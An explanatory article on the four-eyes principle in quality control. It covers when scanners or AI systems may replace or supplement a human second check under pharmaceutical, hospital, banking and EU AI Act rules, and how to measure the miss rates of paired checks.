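# Replacing or Supplementing the Human Second Check with AI: The Four-Eyes Principle in Quality Control

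## What a second check is and the terms needed to discuss it

The four-eyes principle is the rule that a piece of work or a decision counts only after a second person has checked or approved it. Banks apply it to payments, hospitals to dangerous drugs, screening programmes to X-ray images and drug factories to the ingredients of each batch. Scanners, cameras and AI systems can now do part or sometimes all of this checking, so organisations have to decide whether such a system may replace the second person or should only work alongside them.

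In the weighing room of a drug factory, an operator weighs out an ingredient, puts it in a container and labels it. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) then requires a second person to examine the container and confirm that the quality control unit released the ingredient, that the weight agrees with the batch record, and that the container carries the right identification. One person then adds the ingredient to the batch and another verifies the addition.

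A scanner could do the confirming instead of a second person. It would read the bar codes on the container and the mixing equipment and stop the step if the two did not belong together. A commenter raised almost exactly this case with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) during the rule revision that ended in its *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008), and the agency declined to write it into the rules.

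The scanner reads the last container of a night shift as well as the first. But it also passes a container with the right label and the wrong powder inside, where a person who has handled the ingredient for years might notice the colour. There is no longer a second person to sign for the check, and an operator who wants to steal some of a valuable ingredient has one fewer colleague who might notice. How much these differences matter depends on what the second person was there to do.

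### The forms it takes

A second check, in the broad sense, is any examination by a person or a machine of work that someone has already done or examined. An automated checker is a machine or program that performs a check a person used to perform, whether or not it contains any AI. The four-eyes principle is narrower, since it requires a person to make the second check. The entry *Four Eyes Principle* in Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, adds that this person must be independent and competent.

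In banking, the second check usually works by having one employee, the maker, create a payment request and another, the checker, examine and approve it. Kayhan (2024), a fraud risk manager writing for Citigroup, calls this dual approval. The Basel Core Principles, the international standard for bank supervision published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), use "four-eyes principle" as another name for checks and balances, which include segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. Segregation of duties means that no one person handles a whole transaction. The front office makes the deal, and the back office moves the money.

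The two-person rule protects dangerous or secret material. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance of the material by at least two authorised people, each able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures". Each person must therefore understand the task well enough to see the other doing it wrongly. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, the two key slots are too far apart for one officer to reach both. Both people are present throughout the task, whereas in other checks a colleague reviews the work afterwards.

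Radiologists practise double reading, in which two doctors examine the same image. The Japanese screening programme described in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) has two physicians interpret every chest X-ray, at least one of them an expert. Elsewhere, according to *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, the second reader may be a peer of the first or a sub-specialist, often at a referral hospital. If the two readers disagree, the disagreement is resolved through arbitration, which can be done by a third reader or in a joint discussion.

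Nurses and pharmacists use the independent double check. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* defines it as two people separately verifying the information against the instruction, neither knowing the other's result. In a self-check, by contrast, one person confirms their own finished work before moving on. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a chemotherapy dose. A pharmacist recalculates the dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order and compares the result with the syringe.

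The practice has no single origin. Banks have long split the keys or the combination of a vault between employees so that nobody could open it alone. Nuclear forces do the same with weapons, and in 1963 Canada accepted American warheads on its soil under a dual-key arrangement. In American drug manufacturing, second-person checks on ingredients go back at least to the rules of 1978. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the text on adding an ingredient still required one person to add it and a second to verify it, and did not mention equipment. Trade writers also call this requirement the four-eyes principle, as GMP News' *FDA Changes CGMP Rules (21 CFR 210/211)* (2008) does. Despite the shared name, a vault with two keys guards mainly against theft, while a second look at a weighed powder guards mainly against mistakes.

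### The three jobs of a second check

A second check can catch mistakes, deter misconduct and establish who is accountable for the result. Most do some of each, though nobody has worked out in what proportions, and AI is not equally good at all three.

In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) define a check as a comparison of information from two different sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A double check is the same comparison made twice. The definition does not require a person, and Pfeiffer and colleagues note that a bar code scanner can make the comparison. They distinguish checking from two other activities that are often called by the same name. One is producing new information, as when a nurse calculates a dose. The other is a plausibility review, in which a professional uses their own knowledge to evaluate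 information. For example, a nurse might read a prescription and realise, without consulting a second source, that the drug needs a different carrier solution.

So the weighing-room scanner can take over comparing the label with the record, but it can't replace an experienced operator's sense that the powder looks odd. ISMP similarly considers bar code scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming drug, dose and patient at the bedside, but thinks a second nurse may be the best safeguard against errors in programming an infusion pump or mix-ups between lines. Unlike a scanner, an AI model trained on medical texts can also attempt the plausibility review, and a camera system can learn what the powder normally looks like. Such systems still need testing to show whether they do this well enough, but machines are no longer limited to comparison, with all judgement left to humans.

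A second check deters misconduct in a different way. ACT Wiki's *Four eyes*, from the reference site of the Association of Corporate Treasurers, gives a useful test: nobody should be able, in their ordinary work, to commit a fraud or an error and then hide it. Requiring a second person meets this test because a thief then needs an accomplice. Because the two people could still collude, organisations may rotate the pairs. This precaution appears in G5 Cyber Security's copy of *NIST SP 800-53*, a US catalogue of security controls.

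A machine can deter theft to some extent. Nobody can bribe or befriend a scanner, and it keeps a record of every container. Pfeiffer and colleagues observe that a human checker may not dare to raise an error with someone of higher authority, whereas a scanner stops the line whatever the operator's rank. But it checks the same few things every time, so an operator who learns what they are can make sure they are in order. For example, he can take some of the powder and make up the weight with something else, and the label will still scan correctly. An administrator who can change the scanner's settings and delete its records can both commit a theft and conceal it, which the treasurers' test forbids. If the second person was there partly to deter theft, replacing that person means requiring two people to change the machine's settings.

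The remaining job is to establish who answers for the result, usually with a signature. When the second operator signs for the weighed ingredient, the factory knows whom to ask if the batch turns out wrong. Signatures work badly for this when people disagree about what they mean. At one English hospital trust described in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, the second signature was meant under the policy to confirm the right patient, the right drug and the correct pump settings. The nurses thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. The second signer was therefore responsible on paper for pump settings that quite possibly nobody had checked.

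People can also keep signing for a check they no longer really carry out. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the researchers judged the checking itself "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. A machine may be able to replace such a check without missing more mistakes, but the record would no longer name two people.

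An accountable person is the named person or body that must answer for a result, whoever or whatever did the checking. A machine cannot fill this role. It can log that it passed container 212 at 14:05, but it cannot explain itself at a disciplinary hearing, lose its licence or pay damages. When a scanner replaces the second operator, the accountable person might be the first operator, the engineer who approved the scanner or the head of quality. If the factory does not choose one, each can reasonably believe it is someone else.

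### Terms for how well a check works

The miss rate is the share of real errors that a check fails to find. If ten containers carry the wrong label and the checker passes three, the miss rate is 30%. Researchers often report sensitivity instead, which is the share of errors found, here 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a check wrongly flags. A scanner that rejects 50 of 1,000 correct containers because of smudged bar codes has a false alarm rate of 5%. Its specificity, the share of sound items it correctly passes, is 95%. Judging a checker requires both rates, because one that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

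Dependence is the degree to which a second check misses the same errors as the first, and it decides how much a second check is worth. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the standard arithmetic for the ideal case. One inspector finds 70% of faulty components. A second, equally good and completely independent, misses 30% of what the first one missed, so the pair misses 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and finds 91%. In general,

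joint miss rate = (first checker's miss rate) × (share of those missed errors that the second checker also misses).

Consider the case where two inspectors each find 70% of faults when working alone. If the second overlooks 60% of the faults the first missed, because both struggle with the same faint print, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of all faults and finds 82%. If the second overlooks all of them, the pair finds no more than the first inspector would alone. A second checker can also increase false alarms when either checker can reject an item. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound items, independently of the other, together they reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of them.

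Dependence between two checks has ordinary causes. ISMP distinguishes errors that originate within a person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as confusing two drugs in nearly identical packages. A colleague will rarely repeat the arithmetic slip but may well confuse the same two packages, even when working alone. A bar code scanner does not rely on the package's appearance, which is a good argument for pairing it with a person, although it has blind spots of its own.

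A blinded check is one that the second checker makes without seeing the result of the first. ISMP gives an example of a check that is not blinded, in which a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that this is 5 units of insulin. The colleague now knows what she should find. In a blinded check, she would read the order and the syringe herself before hearing any number. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that a person can count pills without knowing an earlier count, but cannot compare two numbers without reading one of them first, which already creates an expectation. Blinding can therefore make a calculation independent, but it only reduces the influence on a pure comparison. It also leaves other sources of dependence, since two nurses who never speak can still misread the same bad label.

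Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because someone or something else shares it. An inspector who only glances at each container because she trusts a colleague to look again is loafing, perhaps without knowing it. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes hospital nurses joking about the "goldfish check", in which someone looks at a bag of saline from so far away that she could confirm only that it contains no goldfish.

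Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without looking for contrary evidence. For example, an operator sees the scanner's green light and adds the ingredient without reading the label. Loafing and automation bias can look the same, but they call for different remedies. The loafer has stopped looking because someone else shares responsibility for the work, so making her own contribution visible may help. An operator with automation bias may be working hard and still trust the green light more than the label.

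### Where people stand once a machine is checking

Bringing in an automated checker rarely removes people altogether. It moves them, and there are three positions they can end up in.

People may keep checking every item. In the weighing room, the second operator would still examine each container, with the scanner as an additional check. If she makes or confirms each decision with the scanner's result in front of her, the arrangement is human-in-the-loop. She could also work blinded and see the scanner's result only afterwards. This position leaves people responsible for all three jobs of the second check, at least formally, and saves the least labour.

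People may check only exceptions. The scanner passes most containers by itself, and the operator examines those it rejects. This is a simple case of triage, which means using an automated checker to decide how much human checking each item gets. Triage can greatly reduce the amount of human checking. However, the operator sees the scanner's false alarms and never its misses, because the containers it wrongly passes do not reach her. However skilled she is, she cannot lower the miss rate unless the factory also sends her some of the passed containers.

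People may instead be responsible for the system as a whole. A quality manager in this role does not routinely examine containers. She decides what evidence is needed before the scanner is put into use, such as a non-inferiority test, which shows that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. She then watches for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the scanner's performance, such as when a new supplier's labels print too faintly. FDA took a similar approach when it told makers of continuous biotech processes that nobody needed to witness each addition, provided a suitable system of human oversight was in place.

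One person can hold more than one of these positions, but problems arise when an organisation puts someone in one and describes her as being in another. For example, a manager who signs for every batch but sees only monthly failure rates is answerable for the system. She cannot know whether a given container held the right powder, so her signature is not a check on that batch, though it may look like one.

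## Deciding what the check must achieve and whether a machine may do it

Before testing a machine, the organisation should write down what the existing second check is for. The written procedure rarely helps much, because it often contains only an instruction to "verify" and a box for initials. It is more useful to ask what would go wrong, and who would notice, if nobody did the second check for a month.

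Without a second operator in the weighing room, the laboratory might still catch a mislabelled container when it tests the finished batch, but too late to save the batch. A slightly wrong weight might or might not show up in the yield. An operator who took 50 grams of an expensive ingredient and recorded them as spillage would probably get away with it. If a patient later fell ill, the record would carry only one name. The second operator therefore helps catch errors, deter theft and share responsibility, and a scanner would take over part of the first job and little of the other two.

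The people who carry out the check should help write this list. At the English hospital trust where nurses understood the second signature differently from the policy, a manager working from the policy alone would have assumed that the second nurse checked the pump settings. A scanner that read only the bag would then have looked worse than the nurse, even though it might have checked everything she did.

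The next step is to read the governing rule, which may forbid the change however well the machine performs. Some rules accept either a person or a machine as the second checker. Others let a machine do the work as long as a person checks the machine, require two people, or reserve final approval for someone in a particular role. The answer often depends on a single word, so a rule that requires "an additional check" may allow a machine, while one that requires "a second person" does not, unless another provision makes an exception.

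Who wrote the rule also matters. A factory cannot change a federal regulation, but many four-eyes rules exist only in an organisation's own manual, and the organisation can rewrite those when it has good evidence.

### Rules that accept a person or a machine

Drug manufacturers in the EU follow guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The part on computers, the European Commission's *Annex 11*, took effect in June 2011. Clause 6 requires an additional accuracy check on critical data entered by hand, such as a weight typed into a batch record. Either a second operator or "validated electronic means" may perform this check. Validating a system means showing, through documented tests, that it does what it is meant to do.

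Suppose an operator reads 12.50 kg on the balance and types 12.05. An electronic check that takes the reading directly from the balance would find the error. A cheaper check that only confirms the number lies between 12 and 13 would pass 12.05 and catch only gross errors such as 125. The factory could validate either check, since each meets its specification. A second operator who looked at the display would have a fair chance of catching both errors.

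The opening principle of Annex 11 deals with this difference. Where a computerised system replaces a manual operation, product quality, process control and quality assurance should not get worse, and the overall risk of the process should not increase. The range check might well fail that standard even though it counts as validated electronic means. To apply the standard properly, the factory needs to know how many errors the second operator was catching, which few factories have measured.

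Clause 6 covers only the number in the record, not whether the right powder is in the container, so a manufacturer cannot cite it as general permission to replace second checks with software.

The text may change. According to *Annex 11 Draft*, regulators published a revised draft in July 2025, together with a draft Annex 22 on AI, which mainly covers how to test such systems. They originally planned to issue final versions from 2026. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but still had to review them in detail. GMP Publishing's *EMA*, a notice on the EU medicines inspectors' work plan for 2026 to 2028, puts most deadlines for the wider revision of the GMP guide at the end of 2028. Until a new version takes effect, the 2011 wording applies.

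Blood transfusion used to offer an even clearer example. A patient who receives blood meant for another patient can die, so staff check identity at the bedside just before they start. Until the end of 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, required them to match the blood to the order and the patient to the blood, using either two people or one person and an automated identification technology such as bar coding. If a hospital used two people, one had to be the qualified person who would give the transfusion. The technology could therefore replace the second person, but not the person giving the transfusion.

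The standards no longer include that choice. The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025), which compares the old and new wording, shows that the commission merged the transfusion requirement into its general requirement for identifying patients. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, requires at least two identifiers for each patient, and the room number cannot be one of them. The requirement's examples of identifiers include bar codes and radio tags, and it does not mention a second person.

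The Joint Commission's *Approved* (2025) describes the revisions as an effort to reduce the burden on hospitals and says they introduce no new concepts, so the deletion should not be read as a finding that the two-person check was useless. Another current standard still requires hospitals to follow state law and their medical staff's policies when giving transfusions. A hospital must therefore consult those laws and policies to find out whether one nurse with a scanner is enough. If it keeps the old choice between two people and one person with a scanner, it does so under its own policy and can no longer cite the accreditation standard as justification.

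Neither version of the bedside check catches every mix-up. If someone wrote the wrong patient's name on the blood sample days earlier, the label on the bag will still match the wristband, and neither a scanner nor a second nurse will detect the error. Replacing the second nurse with a scanner therefore doesn't make this error more likely to get through. The commission guards against it with a separate requirement that staff label blood samples in the patient's presence.

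### Rules that let a machine do the work if a person checks it

American drug manufacturers have less freedom. The FDA last amended section 211.68 of the federal code (eCFR, *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*) in 2008, when it added paragraph (c). This paragraph allows automated equipment to satisfy a requirement that one person perform an operation and another check it, provided that "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation."

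This changed less than it might seem. The FDA had taken the position since 1978 that, when an automated system adds ingredients to a batch, it is enough for one person to verify that the system works. Manufacturers kept asking whether this was really so, and the rule of 2008 wrote the policy into the regulations. It covers the following operations:

- weighing, measuring and subdividing ingredients
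- adding ingredients to the batch
- calculating the yield
- cleaning and maintaining major equipment
- carrying out the other significant steps that the batch record must document

In each of these the machine can take the place of the person who does the work. The person who checks has to stay.

The FDA first proposed that one person verify that the equipment performed the operations "accurately", and some manufacturers worried that this meant repeating every calculation by hand. One commenter argued that validated software needs no such check, since validation is itself an independent check and more reliable than a person looking over the result. The agency rejected this argument because validation shows that the equipment worked when somebody tested it, and the agency wanted a check on how it actually performed. But it agreed that the wording went too far and changed it.

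Suppose a batch should yield 500 kg but yields 480 kg, and software calculates the yield as 96%. The FDA allows a person to check this by repeating the division or by verifying that the equipment functioned properly during the calculation. If the software divides correctly but someone entered 480 kg for a batch that weighed 408 kg, repeating the division has little value, and the person would do better to check the inputs. Section 211.68(b) separately requires checks on the accuracy of the computer's inputs and outputs, with a frequency that depends on the system's complexity and reliability.

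Automated tank cleaning is harder to check, because the person often sees only what the machine reports. Commenters proposed that a message showing a completed cycle without alarms should be enough. The FDA replied that such outputs will normally be key evidence but not necessarily the only evidence. The manufacturer should find out how reliable they are and check them periodically, for instance by testing whether the alarm works, monitoring how much cleaning supply a cycle uses, or examining the rinse independently. An operator who reads "cycle complete" and signs has not checked the message against anything else. Testing the rinse water gives her a second source of information, so she no longer relies only on a sensor that may be stuck.

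In all of this, a machine does the work and a person checks it. Several commenters asked the FDA to allow the reverse as well, with a person doing the work and a machine checking it, like the scanner in the weighing room. The FDA refused each time. It acknowledged that someone might be able to design such a system, but said the change would let manufacturers rely solely on equipment to verify what people had done. The refusals reflected a view the FDA had set out in 1995, that computers malfunction, sometimes with serious consequences, and that no automated system can completely substitute for human oversight.

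The refusal is open to criticism. The permitted and refused arrangements both consist of one person and one machine. Scanners compare two bar codes very well, whereas people tend to lose concentration when they watch a machine that is nearly always right. The agency's reply to the commenter with the scanner was also slightly beside the point. The agency insisted that a person verify steps a machine performs, but in the commenter's example a person performed the step.

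Having the person check last still has an advantage, because she can notice that the screen has frozen or that powder is lying on the floor. If the scanner checks last and fails silently, the operator has already finished and nobody else looks. The size of this advantage depends on how often each kind of failure occurs, and the FDA cited no figures. Its reasoning is also much older than current AI systems. But the regulation has not changed, and manufacturers must comply with it.

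The law therefore has an odd effect in the weighing room, where a factory may automate the first operator's job but not the second's. If an operator weighs the ingredient by hand, a second person must examine the container, and the factory may add a scanner but not use it to replace that person. If equipment does the weighing, one person who checks the equipment is enough. A manufacturer that sells in both markets must meet both sets of rules, so a validated electronic check on a typed weight, which clause 6 of Annex 11 accepts, would not free it from the American requirement.

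Laboratory tests fall outside paragraph (c), so one person signs for the test and a second reviews the records, even if an instrument does all the measuring. The FDA explained that someone typically starts the test and checks that the right equipment is in use and working, so the machine has not replaced the first person. In automated cleaning, by contrast, the agency does not count the operator who selects the programme and starts the cycle as having performed the cleaning. The manufacturer therefore has to look up each operation separately rather than guess from the technology how the agency treats it.

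### Rules that require two people

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires a four-eyes check for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces in a camera image with a database. Under Article 14(5) (European Commission, *Article 14*), an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

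The system's own match does not count as one of the two confirmations. According to the Act's recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people may come from one or more organisations and may include the system's operator. A control room with one operator therefore needs one more person. The recital's reason for the rule is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned.

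The two people are unlikely to be fully independent, since they look at the same blurred picture and both know that the system has already flagged it as a match. The article requires separate verification but does not specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer. An organisation that wants the full benefit should hide that answer from the second person.

The two-person requirement can be lifted for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only if Union or national law treats it as disproportionate for the use in question. A police force that wants to rely on one officer therefore needs to point to such a law, and its own opinion is not enough.

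The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for the same group of high-risk systems. Systems already on the market or in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

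Most quality control falls well outside Article 14(5). A factory that uses an AI camera to find scratched casings is not identifying people, so the Act does not require two people to confirm each rejection. The amending regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component, which is one way an AI system becomes high-risk. According to a recital, systems meant solely for quality control unrelated to safety do not fulfil a safety function. The Act imposes general duties of human oversight for high-risk systems, but these do not require a second person to confirm every decision.

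German banking supervision has an older rule of the same kind, in the minimum requirements for risk management (MaRisk) set by the financial supervisor BaFin. In the 2024 version, a lending decision requires two votes in favour, one from the front office, which brings in the business, and one from a back-office unit independent of it. If the votes differ, the bank must either refuse the loan or pass the decision to a higher level of authority.

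This rule is stricter about who the two people are than about how many people check the file. Two colleagues in the sales department would not satisfy it, because both may want the loan to go through. An AI model that scores applicants might not satisfy it either, particularly if the sales department chose the model and supplies its data. The back office can use such a model to prepare its vote, but must still decide for itself how to vote.

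The exemptions show where the supervisor thinks a second vote is worth the effort. A bank's management may decide that one vote is enough for lending that carries no material risk, and the rules also allow simplifications for loans that third parties initiate. In practice this covers much of the standardised business with private customers, which is also the easiest to automate. So a bank can often automate many small decisions that the two-vote rule does not cover. It should be able to show why it classed these loans as low-risk, since a thousand small loans approved through the same faulty model can add up to a large loss.

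### Rules that reserve approval to a named role

Some rules mainly concern who does the check, rather than how many people do it. Before a batch of medicine goes on sale in the EU, a Qualified Person, an expert whose training and experience meet legal conditions, must certify that the manufacturer made and checked it as the rules and the product's authorisation require. Under Clause 15 of the European Commission's annex, a computer system that records this certification should allow only Qualified Persons to certify, identify and record the person who did so, and use an electronic signature.

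Software may collect the test results, compare them with the specification and list every deviation, and it might do this better than the Qualified Person. But she must still certify each batch herself, so a system that automatically released every batch without deviations would break the rule even if it never made a mistake. Before automating anything around such a role, the organisation should ask what the person in it needs to see to make the decision. A single green field marked "no deviations" lets her decide quickly but gives her little reason to disagree with the software.

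The legal basis of the Qualified Person's role is about to change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the EU had published its new pharmaceutical legislation, which enters into force on 23 December (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). The new acts replace the directive on which Annex 11 rests, with transition periods (*EU Pharma Package*). The reform keeps the Qualified Person. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the conditions for becoming one are now in an annex to the new directive, and that they don't make it much easier for companies to find suitable people. References to particular articles will need updating, but manufacturers have no reason to expect that software will soon be allowed to certify a batch.

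### Whether two people deter misconduct, and what a machine changes

Using a machine for the second check may comply with the rule but remove a protection that the rule doesn't state. If the second person was there partly to prevent theft or bribery, the organisation should ask how well that worked and whether using the machine creates new opportunities for either.

Schickora tested the four-eyes principle in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) with a standard corruption game, in which one player can offer money to another who plays an official, and the official can return the favour at the expense of others. Corruption was higher when pairs of officials had to decide together than when officials decided alone. This casts doubt on the assumption that a second person always helps. Two people who decide together can also talk each other into corruption. However, a game cannot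 reproduce the threat of dismissal or prison, so the result does not show that banks should give up dual approval.

Rotating checkers works better against theft when employees learn only at the start of a shift who will check their work. If one employee in twenty would join in a theft, independently of the others, a thief with one fixed partner has a 5% chance that the partner is willing. If he works with ten colleagues in turn and can choose his moment, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Rotation can therefore help a thief who knows the roster in advance, although each colleague he approaches may also report him.

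If a scanner replaces the colleagues and any of three administrators can change its settings alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If every change needs two of them, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.7%. The true figures would be different, and the game with paired officials is a reason to doubt that people's willingness is independent. But the gap is so large that requiring a second person for changes is probably still the cheapest protection available.

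A corrupt administrator can also do more damage than a corrupt colleague. The colleague can approve only the containers she checks herself, whereas a changed setting applies to every container on every shift until somebody notices. In an AI system, the settings that need protecting include its rejection threshold and its training examples. A supplier of substandard parts might pay an administrator to move the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, which would look like ordinary tuning.

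The drug manufacturing rules restrict who can make changes, but they do not require two people for a change. The European Commission expects manufacturers to change systems only under a defined procedure, to restrict access to authorised people and to record who receives or loses access. It also asks them to consider, based on a risk assessment, whether the system should record all relevant changes and deletions. The American section in the eCFR similarly requires controls so that only authorised personnel change production records. A factory could comply with both and still have one administrator who can loosen the scanner's settings and later restore them.

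An organisation that relied on its second checkers for deterrence should therefore go further than these rules and require two people for each change, preferably with neither reporting to the other. It should store the log where the administrators cannot edit or delete it, and have someone outside their team read it. The four-eyes principle then applies to the machine's configuration instead of each container, which takes far less working time.

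The table combines the purpose of the check with the rule that governs it. If different rules govern different parts of a check, the organisation has to apply the row for each part.

| What the organisation finds | Example | What a machine may take over | Who must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule accepts a person or a machine | A weight typed into an EU batch record | The second check, if overall risk does not rise | The person who does the work |
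| The rule lets a machine work if a person checks it | Automated weighing in a US drug factory | The work, but not the check | One person who checks the machine |
| The rule requires two people | Acting on a remote face match in the EU, from December 2027 | The first proposal, or an additional check | Both people |
| The rule reserves approval to a role | Release of a medicine in the EU | Collecting and comparing the evidence | The holder of the role |
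| Only an in-house policy applies | Inspection of casings for scratches | Whatever the test results justify | Whoever the revised policy names |
| The check also deters misconduct | Weighing of a valuable ingredient | The comparison, if the rule allows it | Two people for every change to the settings |

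## Measuring what the human second check catches

Before an organisation hands a second check to a machine, it needs to measure what share of errors the human checker catches. Otherwise, it will have nothing to compare the machine with once that person has moved to other work. Ordinary records do not give this share, because they include the errors that checkers caught but not those that both people missed.

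The number should describe the two checks together, because the result also depends on how many misses they share.

### An inspection line with two inspectors

Suppose a line handles 50,000 items a month, of which 250 are defective. Two inspectors examine every item in turn, and either can reject it. Each misses 30% of the defects. The first inspector catches 175 and misses 75. If the second inspector's misses are independent of the first's, she misses 30% of those 75, so about 23 defects escape each month, or 9% of the total.

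If both inspectors struggle with the same faint scratches, up to all 75 escape, although each inspector still catches 175 defects a month.

### How to find the misses

The most direct method is to plant defects. The factory takes items with known defects, notes their serial numbers and slips them into the line without telling the inspectors. It then records whether both inspectors, only the first, only the second or neither caught each item. The share that neither catches is the joint miss rate. Someone must retrieve the missed items before they reach a customer.

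Estimating the joint miss rate takes more planted defects than one might expect. If the true rate is 9%, both inspectors will usually miss between 3 and 15 of 100 planted defects, which is too wide a range to be very useful. With 1,000 planted defects, they will usually both miss between 72 and 108, a range normally narrow enough to tell 9% from 12%.

However, planting 1,000 defects in one month would raise the number on the line from 250 to 1,250, and people find defects more reliably when defects are common. Psychologists call the tendency to miss things that rarely appear the low-prevalence effect. Cymek notes that airports counter it by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images of bags so that screeners see more of them. A factory that wants to know its normal miss rate should instead plant only a few defects at a time. Planting 100 a month for ten months raises the defect rate only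 from 0.5% to 0.7%.

The easiest source of planted defects is the reject bin, but it holds only items that an inspector noticed. A test made only of these items will overstate the share of defects that inspectors catch, and it may overstate a machine's share even more if its developers trained it on the same bin. The factory should add defective items that got past both inspectors, such as those that customers returned.

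Repeat inspection by experts doesn't require planting defects. A few experienced people, with more time and better light, re-examine a sample of the items that passed. But if 23 defects escape among almost 50,000 passed items, the experts will find about one in every 2,200 items. A sample of 5,000 would contain two or three, which is far too few to calculate a rate. The experts could instead examine items that the first inspector has passed and the second has not yet seen, where about one in 660 is defective, and then see how many of those defects the second inspector catches. Experts miss some defects too, so their count is a minimum. They are more useful for examining rejected items, because they can quickly establish how many rejections were false alarms.

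The factory can also trace errors found later through complaints, returns or a test further down the line. If each item has a serial number, the records may show who passed it and on which shift. These are real defects missed during normal work, and collecting them costs little. But if customers report ten defects a month, the factory cannot tell whether ten escaped or fifty, since many customers throw a faulty item away without complaining. Returns are better for learning what kinds of defect escape than for counting them.

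A shortcut is to estimate the misses from how many defects both inspectors catch, but this works only if the inspectors are independent. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If each inspector records her own result and catches 175 defects, and 122 or 123 of these are the same items, the estimate is 175 × 175 / 122.5 = 250 defects in total, which is correct because the inspectors in this example are independent.

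Now suppose that the two inspectors tend to miss the same defects, so that 49 escape. Both would then catch about 149 of the same defects, and the same calculation would give a total of 206. Since the inspectors together caught 201, the factory would conclude that about 5 had escaped. As their misses overlap more, the estimated number of escaped defects falls even though the actual number rises. Planted defects avoid this problem because the factory knows how many it planted.

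### How dependence changes the result

Analysts who estimate the risk of human error in nuclear power plants have long had a rough method of accounting for dependence between tasks. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, start from the probability that a person fails at a task considered on its own. If the preceding task has failed, they raise that probability by a fraction of the distance between it and certain failure. The fraction is 5% at low dependence, about 15% at moderate dependence and 50% at high dependence.

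*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reprints the exact formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition. For an inspection line, p is the miss rate of the second check on its own, and the formulas give the share of the first inspector's misses that the second check also misses. Multiplying this share by the first inspector's miss rate of 30% gives the joint miss rate. The table shows the joint miss rates for a second inspector with a 30% miss rate and for a machine with a 20% miss rate.

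| Dependence | Share of the first inspector's misses that the second check also misses | Second inspector, p = 0.3: joint miss rate (escapes a month) | Machine, p = 0.2: joint miss rate (escapes a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 9% (23) | 6% (15) |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 10% (25) | 7% (18) |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 12% (30) | 9% (24) |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 19.5% (49) | 18% (45) |
| Complete | 1 | 30% (75) | impossible |

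For example, at moderate dependence the second inspector misses (1 + 1.8) / 7 = 40% of the 75 defects the first missed, so 30 escape.

The machine is better than the second inspector when both are equally dependent on the first inspector, but their dependence may differ. A machine that misses 20% of defects and is highly dependent on the first inspector lets 18% through, whereas a person who misses 30% and has low dependence lets through only 10%. In that case, replacing the person with the more accurate machine would raise escapes from 25 to 45 a month.

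This could easily happen if the factory trained the machine on items that the first inspector had sorted into good and bad, because the machine would learn to pass the faint scratches that he passes. It would miss 50 of the 250 defects, fewer than the second inspector's 75, but he would also have missed 45 of those 50. He would have missed only 25 of her 75, and her other 50 misses would do no harm because he had already caught those defects.

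By the same arithmetic, the machine is better than this second inspector as long as its dependence is below about 17%, which is slightly above the handbook's moderate level. Two checks together cannot miss more defects than either misses alone, so a machine that misses only 8% would beat the present pair even if the first inspector also missed every one of those defects. The machine in the table therefore cannot be completely dependent, since it would have to miss 30% of defects and it misses only 20%.

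The handbook's formulas were made for people and serve here only as an illustration. They give impossible results for a very good machine. At high dependence, they imply that a machine that misses 5% of all defects would miss more than half of the defects the first inspector missed. Those shared misses would be about 16% of all defects, but the machine misses only 5% in total.

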